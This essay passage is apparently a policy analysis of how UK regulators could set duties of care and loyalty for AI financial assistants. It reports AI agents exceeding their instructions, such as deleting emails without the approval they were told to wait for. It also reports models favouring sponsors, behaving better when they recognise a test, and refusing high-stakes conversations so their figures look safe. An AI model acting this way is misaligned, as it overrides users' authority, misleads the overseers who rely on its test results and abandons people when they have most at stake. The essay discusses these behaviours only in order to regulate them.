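The case for covering delegated acts is strong because agents already exceed their instructions. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that her agent had deleted emails after she told it to recommend deletions and wait for her approval. Genasci Smith and colleagues also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases. Those were security tests, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent will mishandle an ordinary purchase.

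Some of these failures have a cheap technical remedy. An agent now logs in to a bank with its user's credentials, so the bank cannot tell the two apart. If the agent had to present a short-lived credential that named its user, the company running the agent and the task the user had authorised, the bank could refuse a £15,000 transfer when she had approved £500. The credential would also leave a record of who was responsible. The FCA is working on similar questions, and its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

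Few people would lose access under this design, because many agents are for paying customers. But it doesn't cover recommendations, so it could encourage a provider to have its assistant name a sponsored fund, link to it, and leave the saver to buy it.

Duties limited by subject do cover recommendations, but they can discourage providers from answering questions that span several subjects. Suppose a tenant tells an assistant that he is behind on his rent, has two payday loans and cannot sleep. His question involves debt, housing law and health. A duty of care in two of those subjects gives the provider a reason to stop answering when the conversation reaches them, much as the New York bill would. A loyalty rule that bans paid answers gives it no such reason, because the rule takes away income without making an honest answer riskier. This is a good argument for imposing the loyalty rule first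 and widely, and for designing the duty of care more carefully.

### Care that rises with the stakes

Targeted support suggests that firms will help small savers if they don't have to assess each one individually. For an AI assistant, the main cost is human checking, which was 20p per user per month in the earlier example, where a person checked one in every 50 conversations about money. If people checked only serious and hard-to-reverse decisions, and these came up in one conversation in 500, the cost would fall to 2p.

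The provider might avoid even the 2p by refusing those conversations. That would leave people without help when they had the most to lose, and the free tier would look safe in the figures because it no longer made those mistakes. A regulator could treat an unexplained refusal as a failure of care, and require the assistant to give the basic facts and refer the user to somebody who can help, such as a free debt adviser. This only works if such help is available, which is one reason to consider public provision alongside the duty.

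### Tests that protect a provider from liability

Under a safe harbour, a court would presume that a provider had met its duty if its assistant had passed specified tests. British advice firms, wary of the Ombudsman, spent years asking for something similar. The presumption would make a small provider easier to insure.

Australia tested human advisers on procedure, through compliance steps that Michelle Levy's review later recommended abolishing. In 2018 the financial regulator, ASIC, reported on its review of advice from businesses owned by the country's largest financial institutions. In 75% of the files the adviser had not shown compliance with the best-interests duty, but ASIC had significant concerns about the customer's financial position in only 10%. A test of procedure can therefore fail many advisers whose advice did no obvious harm, and it could also pass an adviser who completed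 each step but recommended a poor product.

Tests of an assistant can look at the answers themselves. A tester can ask the same question with and without a sponsor and compare the recommendations, as the researchers at Washington and Princeton did. The number of tests matters a great deal. Greenwood's model passed all three of the situations that tempted it to favour a seller, but a model that gives in 30% of the time would pass three out of three about a third of the time:

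0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34

A model that gives in once in 100 conversations would fail at least one of 300 separate tests about 95% of the time. At the price OpenAI charges developers for its Luna model, 300 short conversations would cost roughly a dollar, so a small provider could afford them. Independent auditors and legal work would cost far more than the computing.

A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use. Needham and colleagues (2025) found that leading models can often recognise when they are being evaluated. Advisers also behave better in front of an inspector, so regulators have long used mystery shoppers. In 2012 the FSA sent them to banks and other firms 231 times. They received unsuitable advice in 11% of visits, and advisers asked too few questions in another 15%. The same method would work on an assistant if the test accounts looked like ordinary ones, and if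 a provider lost the presumption when its live service did worse than its tests.

### Sharing the cost of mistakes

A shared fund, paid for by a levy on all providers, would compensate users. The hypothetical error described earlier would cost a provider 50p per user all at once, which could close a small company. If one provider in 20 made such an error each year, a levy of 2.5p per user per year would cover it.

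This is also the only design that would give users a way to claim compensation, which many wrongly think they already have. Providers would not have to sell this protection as an extra.

Authorised firms already pay for something like this through the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which compensates customers of failed firms, and they resent paying for other firms' misconduct. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* reports that the trade body PIMFA wants a "level playing field for regulated firms". A levy on AI providers would partly meet that demand.

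A provider that shares its losses has less reason to prevent them, so the fund would need to make each provider pay the first part of any claim and charge more to those with a poor record. Correlated losses, which insurers fear, are harder to handle. If 30 small assistants run on one company's model and it develops a fault, all 30 providers will claim in the same week. The fund would be sound only if the model's supplier paid into it too. It would also need a cheap procedure for small claims, because a handler's time could cost more than a £50 loss.

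### A free public assistant

Loosening the rules is one way to help people whom strict duties exclude, and improving what they would use instead is another. In the earlier invented example, 17 in 100 people with no access to a professional could lose their assistant before the duty left the group worse off. If those who lost it could use a public assistant worth £50 a year, each would lose £20 instead of £70, and the figure would rise to 42.

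Mills's seventh recommendation is that the FCA consider convening a free AI service of this kind. It would give people reliable financial information, guidance and support, so that good help doesn't depend on paying for the most capable models. He also worries that the best free alternatives will come with "embedded commercial interests".

| Question | What Mills proposes |
|---|---|
| Scope | Could include routes to debt advice and redress, guidance on pensions and savings, and help with spotting fraud |
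| Operator | The Money and Pensions Service (MaPS), the public body behind MoneyHelper, may be well placed, with the FCA as convenor and sponsor |
| Delivery | One interface for existing services, a commissioned outside product, or an industry service under public-interest governance |
| Funding | Left open, for the partners to settle |

EconoTimes did not name the one recommendation that the FCA left out of its current work in October. The public assistant is the most likely, because it needs money and partners that the FCA does not control, but this is a guess. The FCA is still interested in the subject, which its chief executive returned to in a speech on 30 November, *Financial capability in a digital age* (Rathi, 2026).

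#### What it might cost

Figures for commercial assistants allow a rough estimate of the cost. By the upper estimate, a free ChatGPT user cost 56 cents a month to serve in 2025. At that rate, serving the nine million UK adults who use general-purpose AI for help with money would cost about $60 million (£47 million) a year. Human checks on one in 50 money conversations would add about £22 million, bringing the total to a little under 1% of what British advice firms earned in 2025. Development, testing and telephone staff would add to this, while a service that answered only questions about money might need less computing.

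Levies on financial firms and pension schemes already fund MaPS, and raising them could also pay for the assistant. That would charge banks and insurers for a service that partly competes with OpenAI and Google, which pay no such levy.

#### The record of free guidance

Britain's free guidance services have had more trouble attracting people than satisfying them. The House of Commons Treasury Committee judged the Money Advice Service, a predecessor of MaPS, unfit for purpose in 2013. Pension Wise, which offers people over 50 a free appointment about their pension options, has a better reputation, but most people who could use it don't. In trials for MaPS, the Behavioural Insights Team had pension companies offer to book the appointment when a customer asked to withdraw money. Attendance rose from about 3% to about 11%, so roughly nine in ten people still did not go, although the appointment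 was free and they were about to make a large decision.

A public assistant would have to overcome the same problem while competing with products that people already have on their phones. It would probably reach more people if ChatGPT and its rivals had to refer users to it than if people had to find it themselves. The FCA's *Resilient futures* identifies another obstacle: work on financial capability is scattered across MaPS and government departments in different nations. Mills's plan is meant to fix this, but it would also bring in the Treasury, the Ombudsman, trade associations, charities and firms, so the work could stay scattered.

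The government would also have to decide how personal the service's help could be. Existing guidance often leaves people informed but unsure what to do. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, told International Adviser that the advice gap "will not be closed by giving everyone a plausible-sounding chatbot", because a system has to understand the client. His company has a commercial interest in systems that do, but he is right that a public assistant limited to general information would be less useful than the commercial ones. Since the public assistant would have nothing to sell, the government could reasonably let it make suggestions like those in targeted support.

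Even guidance as simple as "pay off your most expensive debt first" would help some people a lot, but sponsors are unlikely to pay for an assistant to give it. Fewer than 15% of consumers consistently repay their debts in that order, according to the FCA. Someone who puts a spare £500 towards a card charging 20% instead of one charging 35% loses £75 a year.

### Do tiers shortchange poorer people?

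A tiered duty requires less of a provider in some cases than in others, and critics object that the people with the least money will get the weakest version. The objection has some force for targeted support, where a saver with £15,000 gives up both some care and some loyalty.

Lowering the standard of care and relaxing the duty of loyalty need separate justifications. An individual assessment would cost a firm hundreds of pounds, so without the lower standard of care a client with £15,000 to invest would probably get no help from it. There is a weaker case for relaxing loyalty. If the firm could offer her only a fund charging 0.2%, it would earn £30 a year from her instead of the £135 it gets at 0.9%, and it might not serve her. But the provider of an AI assistant that costs £12 a year to run could cover that cost with the £30, so this argument for a weaker loyalty rule for banks does not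 carry over to AI providers.

Tiers can also vary the amount of service while keeping the standard the same. For ongoing advice, the FCA's *PS26/27* (2026) lets firms offer different levels of service to suit different customers, but requires the advice they give to be suitable. Selling loyalty as an extra, as Greenwood's proposal would allow, is harder to defend because many of the people who need it believe they are already protected.

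Uniform duties protect only the people who still get the service. British advisers owe every client suitable advice, but the wealthiest adults are more than five times as likely to get advice as those with £10,000 to £20,000. Part of that difference would exist under any rules, because wealthier people have more to ask about. Much of the rest is due to the fixed cost of taking on a client.

Regulators of AI assistants can avoid much of this conflict by looking at what each protection costs per user. Asking about debts costs a fraction of a penny, and refusing commission on answers costs a few pence a month, so every provider could do both for every user. Human checks cost much more, so regulators could require them only for serious decisions, with the same rule for free users and subscribers. A shared fund could pay for the rare large losses. Subscribers would still get a better model and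 longer conversations, but the assistant would owe free users the same loyalty.

How regulators define a serious decision then matters a great deal. A threshold of, say, £5,000 would bring the inequality back, because it would cover a wealthy user's minor investment but miss a £500 payday loan that could leave someone else unable to pay rent. A threshold set as a share of the user's savings would be fairer, but the assistant would have to collect financial details that many people would rather not give. A list of decisions, such as taking out high-cost credit, responding to an eviction notice and giving up a guaranteed pension, would avoid both problems, because an assistant can recognise these from the conversation without knowing how much money the user has.
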